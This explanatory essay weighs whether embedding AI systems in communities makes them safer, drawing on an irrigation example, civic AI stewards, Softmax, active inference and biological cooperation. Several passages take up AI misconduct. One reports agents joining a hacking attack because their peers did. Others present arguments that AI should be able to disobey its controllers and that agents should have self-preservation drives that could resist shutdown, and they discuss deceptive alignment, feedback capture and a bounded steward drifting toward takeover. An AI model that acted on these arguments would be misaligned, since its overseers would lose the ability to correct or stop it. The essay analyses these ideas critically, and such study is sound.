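# Whether embedding an AI system in ecological and social systems makes it safer

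## What it means to embed an AI system, and what would count as safer

In embedded design, an AI system depends on the community or ecosystem where it acts, and that community or ecosystem keeps shaping the system for as long as it runs. Advocates think this makes AI safer, and contrast it with the external optimiser, a system that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can and treats the world as separate and unresponsive. Critics think a capable system will have reasons to gather influence wherever its builders place it, and that close ties to a community give it more ways to do so. The dispute is hard to follow because AI theorists already used "embedded" to mean something else, and because "safer" covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

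### One valley, two systems

Suppose a farming valley has one river, one main canal and a few hundred farms, and the water office puts an AI system in charge of the canal gates. Each morning the system takes in the forecast, the river level and readings from soil sensors, and sets how far each gate opens. That makes it an agent, which in this field means anything that takes in observations and selects actions. Its objective is the quantity its actions should raise, such as the valley's total harvest. An optimiser is a system that searches through possible actions for the one that scores best on an objective. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the simplest version as arg max f(a), which returns the action a that the function f scores highest.

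Usually nobody can write f down in full, so the system learns from reward, a number it receives after each action and is trained to increase. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies this kind of learning, commonly models the situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (how dry each field is, how full the river is), a set of actions A (the gate settings), a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward R, and a discount factor γ, normally below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the subscripts count days. P and R stay fixed whatever policy the system follows.

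If the water office builds an external optimiser, it rewards the system for tonnes of grain. The designers train the system on twenty years of farm records and fix its objective before switching it on. The office could instead build an embedded steward with several feedback channels, through which information from people or the surroundings about how the system is doing changes its behaviour. Farmers can contest an allocation and get it changed. River sensors trigger limits on withdrawals when the flow drops. A local council can rewrite the priorities or refuse to renew the steward's licence. The external optimiser also has a feedback channel, the harvest figures, but nobody in the valley can use it to change the system's objective.

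Water agencies already use software of roughly this kind. Daily Pakistan's *IWMI, University of Manchester Roll Out AI-Based Water Allocation Tool* (2025) describes a planning tool for the Indus irrigation network, which serves more than 238 million people. Managers use the tool to compare scenarios, and its developers built it with the federal and provincial water agencies. In China, according to Global Times' *China's mega water diversion project upgrades its 'smart brain'*, a language model suggests which gates to open on the canals that carry water north. Farmers are often left out. Down To Earth's *GIS Day*, an article on canal irrigation in India, reports that mapping data mostly stay with technical specialists and that farmers have little say in decisions based on those data.

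The yield optimiser can do exactly what its designers asked and still damage the river. Suppose it learns to deliver water just when roots can take it up, so that less runs off the fields and harvests rise. Some of that runoff used to seep back to the river and the aquifer, where people downstream relied on it. *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) points to long-standing evidence that more efficient irrigation rarely frees up water for the public. Farms may even consume more water than before and make scarcity worse, according to a summary by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Harvest figures don't measure this loss, and the valley's own farmers have no reason to complain while their crops do well. The embedded steward would therefore do better only if it had a channel for the losses downstream, such as a flow gauge at the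 valley's mouth or a seat on the council for the town below it.

A fixed target is not always harmful. Nation Thailand's *Thailand and Japan expand Paditch irrigation to boost farm yields* describes automatic gates along one ditch in Lampang province. Each gate closes when the water in its field reaches a set level. Farmers at the head of the ditch had been taking more water than they needed. With the gates in place, the wait for water at the far end fell from four or five days to about one.

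### Two senses of "embedded"

Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that every real agent is embedded in its world. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so events can alter her. Her choice of action is also a fact about the world she is reasoning about.

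Much of the theory of rational action describes an agent like Alexei. The standard idealisation is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect learner, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. That assumption is false for any irrigation system. Both versions of the allocator run on a computer in a pump house that can flood, draw power from the valley's grid, and need a technician whom the water office may not pay next year, so they are equally embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. Choosing an embedded design means deciding what a system depends on and who can change it. Since no system stands outside the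 world, "external optimiser" likewise describes a way of building and modelling a system.

A result about one sense of embedding may not hold for the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect. But an agent that models itself as part of the world can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and cooperate. If two valleys on one river ran the same water allocator, they might leave each other water for this reason. But the agents cooperate because they are alike, and a farmer is not much like an allocator,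 so the result may not extend to farmers, and it doesn't give them a way to correct a gate.

The modeller also partly decides where the agent ends and the world begins. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, places the boundary at the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". It puts the calculation of reward outside the agent, because reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The chapter stipulates this separation, but in the valley reward may come from gauges, surveys and farmers' opinions, all of which the allocator's actions can affect. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities change with the boundary chosen. A council vote to cut withdrawals is the system correcting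 itself if the boundary includes the council, but an outside restraint if it includes only the software. Anyone who calls an embedded system self-correcting therefore needs to specify the boundary.

The external optimiser's main weakness is that its model leaves out how the world responds to it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, list the assumptions behind it: that the world produces data independently of what the system does, that conditions after release match those in training, and that other agents are patterns to predict rather than players who will respond. Suppose farmers near the head of the canal notice that the allocator favours dry fields, and some move their soil sensors to the driest corner. The probabilities in P no longer hold, because the allocator's own policy has changed them. Trivedi and colleagues write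 these policy-dependent probabilities as P_π. They argue that the harder a system exploits past regularities, the faster the people around it adapt and make those regularities obsolete. The embedded steward has to deal with the same farmers, but its advantage, if it has one, is that its designers expected them to respond.

### Four claims and three objections

"Embedding makes AI safer" contains at least four claims.

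The feedback claim is that feedback from people and surroundings lets a community catch and correct a system's errors. For example, a farmer reports a dry field, and the steward changes the watering schedule before the crop dies. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, presents this kind of responsiveness as a complement to existing safety methods.

The dependence claim is that an AI system has a reason for restraint when it needs other parties. A steward that needs the farmers' data and the council's licence could lose both by treating them badly. This gives the community leverage, which is what one party can withhold from another, or the penalties it can impose, if cooperation ends. The community applies a sanction when it uses that leverage against a partner that fails to cooperate, for example by cutting off data or retiring the steward.

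The membership claim is that belonging to a mutually dependent group changes a system's goals, so that it comes to share the group's goals rather than merely comply with them. This is by far the most ambitious of the four claims. Its best-known form is organic alignment. *Scaling alignment*, the mission statement of the company Softmax, uses this term for agents in such a group taking on the shared goal of the group's flourishing.

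The simpler, local-scope claim is that a system confined to one valley can damage only that valley. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes AI stewards on this model, but says in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that their boundedness is "not intrinsic but engineered", through measures such as resource caps and expiry dates.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A steward with a six-week licence and control of one canal can do only limited damage, even if it ignores every complaint. Another might share none of the valley's goals and behave well only because the council can retire it, so its good conduct would last only as long as the council kept that power. Making one claim true can also undermine another. Suppose the steward runs the canal so well that after ten years nobody remembers how to work the gates by hand. The valley now depends on the steward more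 than the steward depends on the valley, so the steward has the leverage the valley used to have.

There are three objections to this. First, a capable steward has an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to seek something such as resources or influence because it helps with almost any goal. The steward therefore gains from controlling more water and information, however benign its purpose. Second, it can benefit from feedback capture, which means influencing the source or route of feedback so that the signal improves while the thing it was meant to measure does not. Third, when software, farmers, sensors and the council all shape each decision, people investigating a ruined season may be unable to find the part that failed, or to shut it off without stopping the water.

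Some advocates accept much of this. Tang and Green concede on their Civic AI project's website that a steward can seek power inside its permitted scope, and they want outside infrastructure to verify its caps. People can also capture a steward. *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a three-hour design workshop with fifteen people, where participants foresaw community members gaming a steward's rules for their own benefit and asked who would govern the steward. Such a workshop can identify problems worth looking for but cannot show how common they would be.

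### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares two systems of equal capability. If the water office builds its steward on a weak model and its yield optimiser on a strong one, the steward may do less harm only because it is less capable. The choice of model can affect the result more than the choice of design. In a study on its alignment research blog, Anthropic compared organisations of AI agents with single agents on tasks that set business goals against ethics. The organisations made worse trade-offs with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, but the gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a model tested specifically for safety in agent work. The two systems should also deliver similar amounts of useful work, because a steward that keeps every gate shut takes no water from the people downstream but leaves the farms with none.

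The tester also has to specify what the embedded system is being compared with, and both critics and advocates of embedding tend to choose a comparison that favours their side. Trivedi and colleagues reasonably object that critics compare a well-aligned single system with a poorly understood group of interacting ones, even though the single system will also have to interact with that group once it is in use. Advocates similarly compare a well-run steward with a yield maximiser that has no limits, which few water offices would install. A more demanding comparison is a yield optimiser with a legal cap on withdrawals, which is close to one of the remedies that Grafton and colleagues recommend for irrigation in general. Resource caps and expiry dates can be applied to an external optimiser as easily as to an embedded steward. If only the steward has them, a good result may be due to the caps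 rather than to embedding.

Harm has to be measured independently of the feedback the system receives. Suppose that complaints in the valley fall by half. The steward may be sharing water better, but it may also have learned to satisfy the twenty loudest farmers, or the rest may have given up complaining. To find out, someone has to measure river flow and well depth with instruments that have no connection to the steward's training, and visit the farmers who never write in. People will be tempted to feed any good measure of this kind into the system as another signal, but it would then no longer be an independent check.

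The measure must also cover enough of the system's effects. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which are estimated to cut operating emissions by an average of 21% per vehicle. But when manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure are included, autonomous electric vehicles may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric ones. Like the per-vehicle figure, a valley-wide harvest count leaves out wider effects.

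Finally, the people in the test have to be able to react. Replaying twenty years of farm records is not enough, because the farmers in those records cannot respond to the AI, for example by moving their sensors. Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation dynamic when its test cases depend on the policy under test because other parties adapt to that policy, and they judge that no existing method yet meets all of their requirements for one. The score from such a test measures the farmers, council and software together. That is appropriate if the claim is about the whole arrangement, but it makes it harder to tell how much the AI contributed.

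No single kind of evidence meets all these conditions. Biology has long-lived cases of mutualism, a relationship between two populations that leaves each better off than it would be without the other. These cases can show which conditions keep the partners from exploiting each other, but not whether a steward and a valley meet those conditions. Formal theory can prove that an incentive follows from a set of assumptions, and one counterexample can refute the claim that embedding always helps, but a proof doesn't show how often the assumptions hold. Simulations and laboratory experiments are the best way to hold the model constant and change only the design, though they use artificial communities and short time spans. Observations of systems in use involve real people but seldom include a proper comparison group. Accident reports can show how one failure spread and what stopped it. They leave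 out the days when nothing went wrong, so they cannot by themselves give a rate.

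## The arguments that embedding makes AI safer

Advocates of embedded design agree that the external optimiser is a bad model but disagree about most other things, so a reader can accept one of their arguments and reject the rest. Some want AI systems that value their own survival, while others want systems that accept retirement. Some expect cooperation to emerge once agents depend on one another, while others think people have to build it through rules and institutions.

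### People react to the systems that act on them

The argument that needs the fewest assumptions about future AI comes from Trivedi and colleagues, who illustrate it with a scenario set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems, each trying to win confirmed seats for its own users, learn to make phantom bookings. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the phantom bookings as real demand. Although each system does exactly what its designers asked, the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants, surge prices for tables that don't exist and hundreds of people without dinner.

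For example, suppose 300 parties want to eat in a district with 300 tables, and in the old booking records each party holds one table. A system trained on those records finds that holding two tables for each party and dropping one at the last minute gets its users a table 99 times in 100. Once every system does this, the first 150 parties hold all 300 tables, and the spare tables come free too late for the other 150 parties to use. A user's chance of getting a table is now 50%. If the restaurants respond by taking two bookings per table, the reservation systems have a reason to hold three or four tables per party.

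In the previous section's notation, the records describe a world with transition probabilities P, but the actual evening follows P_π because other parties have reacted to the policy π. Trivedi and colleagues use the term endogenous non-stationarity for cases where releasing a policy causes other agents to adapt, which changes the transition probabilities or the reward. A change with an outside cause, such as the tourist season, doesn't count. The train-test-deploy gap is J_train(π) − J_deploy(π), where J is the expected discounted reward, calculated under P for J_train and under P_π for J_deploy. With a reward of 1 for each party that gets a table, the gap in the example is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Testing the system on more of the old records would not reveal the gap, because in all of them the other parties hold one table each.

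The paper also gives a condition under which training harder makes things worse. A policy with adjustable settings θ is self-undermining at θ if ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0, which means that the adjustment that most improves the training score lowers performance after release. The proof splits the effect of an adjustment into a direct effect, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, and an indirect effect through everyone else's reactions. If the direct effect is positive but the reactions hurt the system by a larger amount, the total is negative. For example, holding a second table helps a system's users only until its rivals do the same.

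The proof assumes that the reactions hurt the allocator's performance, but sometimes they don't. If farmers respond to a good watering schedule by looking after their soil sensors, the allocator does better in the valley than it did on the records, and the gap is negative. The result therefore shows when training against a fixed world will fail, but not how often that happens.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very clever system could not predict the reactions, because no records exist of a world that already contains the new system, people who know a system is forecasting them will respond to the forecast, and the possible combinations of responses are too many to model. They add that even a perfect forecast would give the people affected no chance to contest a decision. They conclude that designers should test systems against parties who adapt, design the surrounding institutions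 along with the software, and protect people's ability to learn and decide for themselves.

The evidence for the feedback claim is indirect. It comes from other researchers' studies, which found, for example, that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps and that pricing algorithms can learn, without communicating with each other, to charge more than a competitive market would allow. These studies are strong evidence that people and programs adapt. But they don't compare an embedded system with an external optimiser in the same setting, so they can't show that embedding would have prevented the harm.

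In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) also worries that AI systems that each behave as intended can form a harmful group. Großmann extends this reasoning to the group itself, arguing that even a well-aligned group can do damage when it encounters outsiders, institutions and changing incentives. For example, a steward that served its own valley perfectly could leave the next valley without water.

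Trivedi and colleagues also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative AI without anyone designing for it. Selection favours cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheats before they do much damage. But AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries, and their operators can retrain them or release them again in a way that hides who is responsible.

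### Local stewards

A system that stays in one place and serves one community would meet some of those conditions, because the people there would know which system they were dealing with and would deal with it again. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, at the Institute for Ethics in AI in Oxford, propose roughly this design under the name civic AI. They borrow its structure from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, acting competently, learning from the person receiving the care whether it worked, and caring together with others in solidarity. Tang and Green add symbiosis, by which they mean AI that exists as a shared good of the community. Their model for the steward is the kami, a Shinto spirit that lives in a particular patch of land and watches over it.

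The feedback claim starts from the premise that values differ between communities and change over time, so no objective written in advance will capture them. A system that keeps asking the people it serves, and adjusts to their answers, can follow the changes. The local-scope claim adds two premises, that a steward designed for "enoughness" has no use for resources beyond what its community needs, and that a steward that values the community's relationships more than its own continuation will let people switch it off. The mission page for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* describes such a system as "accepting self-effacement to prioritize relational health over survival".

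That phrase describes a disposition, but not how to train it into a capable system or check that the training worked. Tang also proposes caps and expiry dates, which are less demanding because they work on a steward of any disposition, as long as it can't get around them.

The Institute cites vTaiwan, a platform for participatory democracy in Taiwan, as a precedent. vTaiwan is good evidence that software can support public deliberation, but it is weak evidence about stewards because the parties who had to listen and give way were people. Its record can't show whether an AI system with goals of its own would do the same. The case for civic AI is easier to defend than the one that follows because civic AI is meant to work alongside existing safety methods.

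### Coming to share the group's goals

Softmax wants to align AI systems by making them members of a group instead of controlling them. According to Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*, Shear, who founded the ten-person San Francisco start-up with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, thinks the same general principles govern alignment in an ant colony, a human team and the cells of a body. Shear also founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI.

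The case against control in Softmax's *Align to flourish* comes down to four steps:

1. To control an AI system, someone has to place a person or a set of rules above it.
2. The person or the rules will sometimes be wrong.
3. The more intelligent the system, the more often it will be following an instruction that is worse than its own judgement.
4. So control works best on weak systems, where people need it least, and worst on strong ones, where they need it most.

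Organic alignment, by contrast, is meant to improve as agents become more intelligent. According to the membership claim, once mutual dependence has led agents to share the group's goal, a more intelligent agent is better at working out what that goal requires.

The third step is plausible for questions of fact. A very capable allocator may well know better than the council how much water a field needs. But whether farms upstream should give up part of a harvest for the town below depends on what people want and what they owe each other, and greater intelligence doesn't give a system the authority to decide that. The argument also shows at most that obedience does more harm as systems improve. It takes another argument to show that a system is safer if it can disobey, because a system that can refuse a harmful order can also refuse a justified order to stop. Shear accepts that organic alignment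 would produce systems that can disobey. a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* reports his view that the control-and-steering approach is fatally flawed and that AI must be able to refuse harmful requests.

The positive argument has a similar gap. Intelligence helps an agent align itself only if the agent already has the group's goal. If it cooperates because cooperation benefits it, more intelligence makes it better at noticing when that is no longer true. Softmax's examples, such as liver and muscle cells, families and nations, are mostly groups whose members would find it hard to leave. An AI system that could maintain its own hardware and power supply could leave more easily, so the membership claim may hold only as long as the dependence claim does.

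Softmax's evidence so far consists of these analogies and a research plan. The company trains groups of agents by reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds. It first wants small groups to learn to align, and its mathematical theory to describe how they do it. If that works, each group becomes a larger and more capable agent, and the behaviour of several such agents together becomes the training environment for the next level. Softmax would repeat the cycle until its agents could reach organic alignment with people. Because people come in only at the end, success at the earlier levels would show only that simulated agents can align with one another. The hardest step, alignment with people, would remain untested until the agents were at their most capable.

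Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. On Twitter, he compared its failures to cancer and failures of control to coups, and said that a group needs something like an immune system as well as members who keep trying to stay aligned. On this view, an AI that tries to grow until it dominates everything else has already become cancerous. A critic pointed out that an immune system helps only if defence is not much weaker than attack, and nobody knows whether that will be true of advanced AI.

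Another reader of Softmax's announcement objected that tribes and nations, which Softmax counts among the groups that align organically, also produced Stalin and Mao. The critic suggested that such rulers may appear to share the group's goals while they are weak and pursue different ones once they are strong, an alternative to the usual explanation that power corrupts. AI researchers call the corresponding failure in a trained system deceptive alignment. The critic added that AI members of a group might come to regard the humans in it as parasites. Stalin and Mao also ran steep hierarchies, so their cases hardly favour control, but they do show that growing up in an interdependent group and belonging to it are not enough to ensure alignment.

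Belonging to a group can also draw an agent into wrongdoing. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but carried on. One cited its peers' participation as part of its reason.

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues at the company VERSES AI propose a different route to shared goals, through a network in which people and machines exchange beliefs (*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, 2024). In their framework, active inference, an agent has a generative model, which is a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world cause what the agent senses. The agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions so that the model keeps fitting what it observes.

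Friston and colleagues argue that agents who interact come to share parts of their models. For example, someone in a dark room who feels first a tail, then several legs, then a trunk can conclude that the room contains an elephant. Six people who each touch one part can reach the same conclusion faster by talking, but only if they share a language and agree on what a trunk is. Friston and colleagues argue that shared models also provide shared narratives, and that shared goals emerge from those narratives.

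The last step is the weak one, because two parties can share an accurate model of the world and want opposite things from it, as a hunter and a deer may both know where the water is. Friston and colleagues themselves say that a network would have to avoid predator–prey relationships and the loss of a healthy diversity of views. They also expect existing hierarchies of power to distort whatever people build, and call for regulation and social policy to deal with this. In their January 2024 roadmap, they rate the theory of such shared intelligence as established, but proof of principle and deployment as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years.

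### Removing the reward function

Friston and colleagues also want to change what an agent pursues. In active inference, an agent assigns high probability to the outcomes it prefers and acts to bring them about. It scores a course of action by the information it expects to gain plus the expected value of the outcomes, where an outcome's value is the logarithm of this preferred probability. Ordinary reward maximisation is a special case in which the agent is nearly indifferent to everything except one outcome, reward. An agent with many preferences has to satisfy several constraints at once, which should make it less likely to maximise a single number at the expense of everything else.

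Suppose the designers of the valley's allocator give a probability of 0.99 to the river staying above its minimum flow and 0.7 to a good harvest. Letting the river run dry then carries a penalty of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 units, and a poor harvest carries one of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the allocator will give up a harvest to protect the river. This is better than rewarding tonnes of grain, but the designers have still written an objective. The allocator protects the river because they included it, and it will not protect the aquifer if they forget to include that too.

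Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that a system with no reward function has nothing to game. Zare's proposal, RECLAIM, is a population of small neural networks living on a grid through which streams of data flow. No one trains the networks towards a task. Each has an energy budget E, which changes at every step according to

E(t+1) = E(t) + αCV − βK − γ,

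where V is the amount of data the network processes, K is the cost of the computing, γ is a fixed cost of staying alive, and α and β are constants. C measures how economically the network predicts what data will arrive next. It equals (V_in/V_repr) · exp(−error), the size of the input divided by the number of active nodes, scaled down as prediction errors grow. Networks that run out of energy disappear, and those with a large surplus reproduce with random mutations.

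Zare's argument rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies when there is a gap between what designers measure and what they intend. Zare argues that no such gap exists here because the energy equation doesn't stand in for any human intention. The networks also can't do better by flattering a human rater, because no human rates them.

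Yet Zare concedes that the equation is a selection criterion and formally acts as a fitness function, the score that decides which candidates reproduce in an evolutionary algorithm. Zare also lists ways that networks might exploit it. One is to shrink to a single active node. With an input of 100 numbers, this makes the first factor of C equal to 100 even if the network predicts badly. Zare's remedy is to choose constants so that α · V_in · exp(−error) stays below γ for any such trivial strategy. If α and γ are both 1 and the computing cost is ignored, a trivial network with an error of 5 gains about 0.67 units per step, which is less than γ, so it doesn't survive. With an error of 4, it gains about 1.83 and survives with a surplus. The designer therefore has to foresee the loophole and close it, as designers of reward functions already must.

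The gap between measure and intention also returns when someone wants the population to be useful. Zare hopes that it will develop reasoning and analogy, but admits that the equation may favour networks that only memorise short patterns. A water office that chose its allocator from this population would want water shared fairly, but the networks would have survived by predicting data with few resources, under an equation that has no term for harm to people.

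Zare is right on a narrower point, that a system without human raters cannot learn to please them. But removing the raters also removes the channel on which the feedback claim depends. The researcher can set the data streams, energy requirements and mutation rates but can't specify behaviour, and Zare leaves open whether complex networks might evolve goals that diverge from survival in their environment. The proposal is still theoretical. Its six testable predictions cover matters such as specialisation and growing complexity, and none concerns safety for people.

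### Vulnerability and care

RECLAIM uses the threat of death to select efficient networks, while *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) gives it a moral role. The paper starts from two facts about living bodies. A body is part of its environment, so events can damage the organs it uses to sense, decide and act. It also drifts towards death unless it works to stay alive. An artificial agent built under the same conditions would need a drive to keep itself going. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it should keep its options open.

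In this argument, having options is formalised as empowerment, the influence an agent's actions have over what it can later observe. Empowerment is usually measured as the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the outcome. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A dead agent has an empowerment of zero because it can no longer influence anything.

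The argument then adds that other agents can widen or narrow an agent's future options. A farmer who clears the canal and mends the pump keeps the allocator's options open, so the allocator has a reason to keep that farmer in business, as the dependence claim holds. Christov-Moore and colleagues further suggest that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings. It may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself and so care for them directly, which would support the membership claim.

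The first of these steps protects only useful partners. A farmer at the end of the canal who maintains nothing and uses a lot of water would have little to offer the allocator. Whether vulnerability leads to care for such people depends on the second step, and the paper's own evidence raises doubts about that step. The paper cites simulations in which two agents each had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not show care. Care appeared only when each agent's drive counted the partner's deviation from balance as well as its own. So mortality and observation were not enough, and the agents helped because their designers had made the partner's welfare part of what they pursued. In another simulation the paper cites, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move more freely. No one had told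 it to help, but its designers had included the pet's states among those it represented.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortal agents would also be cautious, because they would learn to avoid actions that can't be undone. This could be useful in an allocator that might otherwise drain an aquifer. But the most irreversible event for an agent is its own end, and by definition, shutdown has the lowest possible empowerment. They admit that building in self-preservation "carries risks", since an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous still, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They report no experiment that tests either claim. Their agent is close to the opposite of Tang and Green's kami, which should give up its own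 survival when the community's relationships require it.

### Tang and plex on whether a bounded system stays bounded

In October 2025 Tang discussed the future of such stewards with plex, a researcher with about ten years in AI safety. Tang first conceded that, by default, an agent that maximises beats one that settles for enough. Tang hoped that humans and AI might merge into a larger whole, as the ancestors of mitochondria merged into cells, and keep some agency inside it. But plex expected people to become an unneeded appendage, because systems that gave human input less weight in their decisions would outcompete the others.

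To explain this, plex used the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which artificial Minds run spaceships where humans live well. Suppose the Minds were rivals and a rule required each ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans. Each Mind would look for the arrangement that met the rule with the fewest resources, since anything it used on people would be unavailable for competing with the other Minds. Tang compared this to a citizen who is required to keep a garden and puts in a plastic one. plex answered that the other Minds might well notice the plastic, but no system at the top would punish it.

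Tang agreed, and extended the example to a newcomer that spends nothing on gardens and is too strong for anyone to punish. plex granted that this outcome is avoidable if the most powerful agents jointly commit to protecting certain values. Both wanted a stable system at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves room for freedom beneath it. This was a considerable concession for an advocate of local stewards, because it means the stewards' safety depends on an authority above them.

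Tang proposed to reach that point in stages. People would first align today's recommendation systems, then use them to improve human coordination, and only then build kami that each care about one community. plex accepted every stage but the last. plex argued that a reasonably powerful system with some ability to shape itself will tend towards clearer thinking and greater influence, so its boundedness is unstable. In plex's view, either the builders would find the last stage very hard, or one group would go ahead without noticing the difficulty and its system would take over. If plex is right, the local-scope claim fails for the most capable stewards, where it matters most.

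Tang was less worried about groups going ahead. Tang argued that if everyone knew bounded, steerable systems gave better returns, investors would shun unbounded ones as irresponsible, as they would now shun Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex thought companies would earn more the fewer limits they placed on their AI, until one system became capable enough to kill everyone. Tang asked why, in that case, people had stopped making Freon. plex answered that good replacements cost little and public pressure was strong, and that nobody has yet held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. Tang corrected this history, saying that the replacements were not ready and that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, set a deadline that forced companies to develop them.

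The correction weakens plex's first reason but not the one about AI's importance. It also conflicts with Tang's own starting point. If governments had to act before the alternatives were profitable, Freon is an example of regulation overriding the market, and it gives no reason to expect bounded AI to be more profitable than unbounded AI. A treaty on AI would also face a problem that plex raised. Boundedness is a matter of degree, and detecting how far a company has moved towards an unbounded system takes much more effort than hiding it.

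Tang and plex then discussed a slower danger, in which people hand over one decision after another because each step is convenient. Tang proposed making human preferences impossible to overlook, using local and regional dashboards that might, for example, track polarisation minute by minute. An AI system could then no longer exploit the gap between what people want and what others can see they want. plex agreed that dashboards would help, and perhaps keep people safe at much higher levels of capability, depending on how well they withstood Goodhart's law. But the added safety might not last long. If capability hypothetically doubled every six months, dashboards that stayed reliable until systems were four times as capable would help for only one year. plex feared that after that, people could lose things they had not known they could lose, even while every measure looked healthy.

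Tang replied that moral philosophy is hard only when it has to cover everyone, and fairly easy within a small community. plex found this plausible, but worried that decisions that each looked good locally could add up to something nobody wanted. Tang relied on subsidiarity to prevent this. Under that principle, communities settle what they can among themselves and refer only the rest to higher levels, as in the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. plex thought this might work, but could not see what would stop failures from spreading as the system grew.

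By the end, plex and Tang agreed that a society would have succeeded if it were coordinated enough to see that the next step was unsafe and not take it. plex considered Tang's work on coordination one of the most useful approaches available, but still expected strong AI agents to require a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability. Tang hoped that simulations could settle some of the disagreement, and mentioned one in which agents called Clips try to turn everything into paperclips and agents called Cogs defend against them. plex welcomed the data but doubted that it would generalize far to highly capable systems, which, unlike agents in a toy world, understand their situation and know they could defeat the people testing them.

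## What biology and ecology show about stable cooperation

The liver cells that Softmax cites and the mitochondria that Tang cites are examples of cooperation that has lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Biologists have worked out much of what keeps such partners cooperative. These cases support embedded design only to the extent that the same mechanisms could work between a steward and its valley.

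### Cells in a body

Multicellular life has evolved at least 25 times, according to *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022), but most of the results are loose groups whose cells can still live and reproduce alone. In animals, plants and a few other lineages, cells can't survive outside the body, and most leave no descendants beyond it. A liver cell's descendants die with the animal, so biologists have to explain how natural selection could favour genes that limit a cell's reproduction in this way.

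The explanation depends on relatedness, r, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent. A gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses and b is the number the recipient gains. Suppose the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains 1.5. For full siblings, r is 0.5, so rb is 0.75 and the gene dies out. For cells descended from one fertilised egg, r is 1, so rb is 1.5 and the gene spreads. In a clone, selection therefore favours anything that increases the reproduction of the whole body, whichever cells reproduce less as a result.

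Most familiar animals develop from a single cell in each generation, so the cells in each body start out genetically identical. This bottleneck also exposes selfish mutations. A mutant cell that divides too fast can thrive inside a cooperative body, but if it founds a new body, every cell there carries the mutation and the body does badly. Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm, so mutations elsewhere in the body can't be passed on to the next generation.

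Biologists haven't settled how much the bottleneck matters. For decades, laboratories have kept flatworms that reproduce only by splitting, and these seem to function as well as sexual strains. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared species from several lineages that became multicellular independently, and found that those with strict bottlenecks had no more cells or cell types than those that reproduce by splitting.

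Clonal growth, in which cells stay together after dividing, looks like a firmer requirement. The amoebae of one slime mould instead gather from the soil to build a stalk topped with spores, and the cells in the stalk die. The gathered amoebae have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet selfish lineages that get more than their share of places in the spores can still spread. Howe and colleagues report that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only through clonal growth. Softmax describes individual cells that "learn to come together", which is how the slime mould forms its body.

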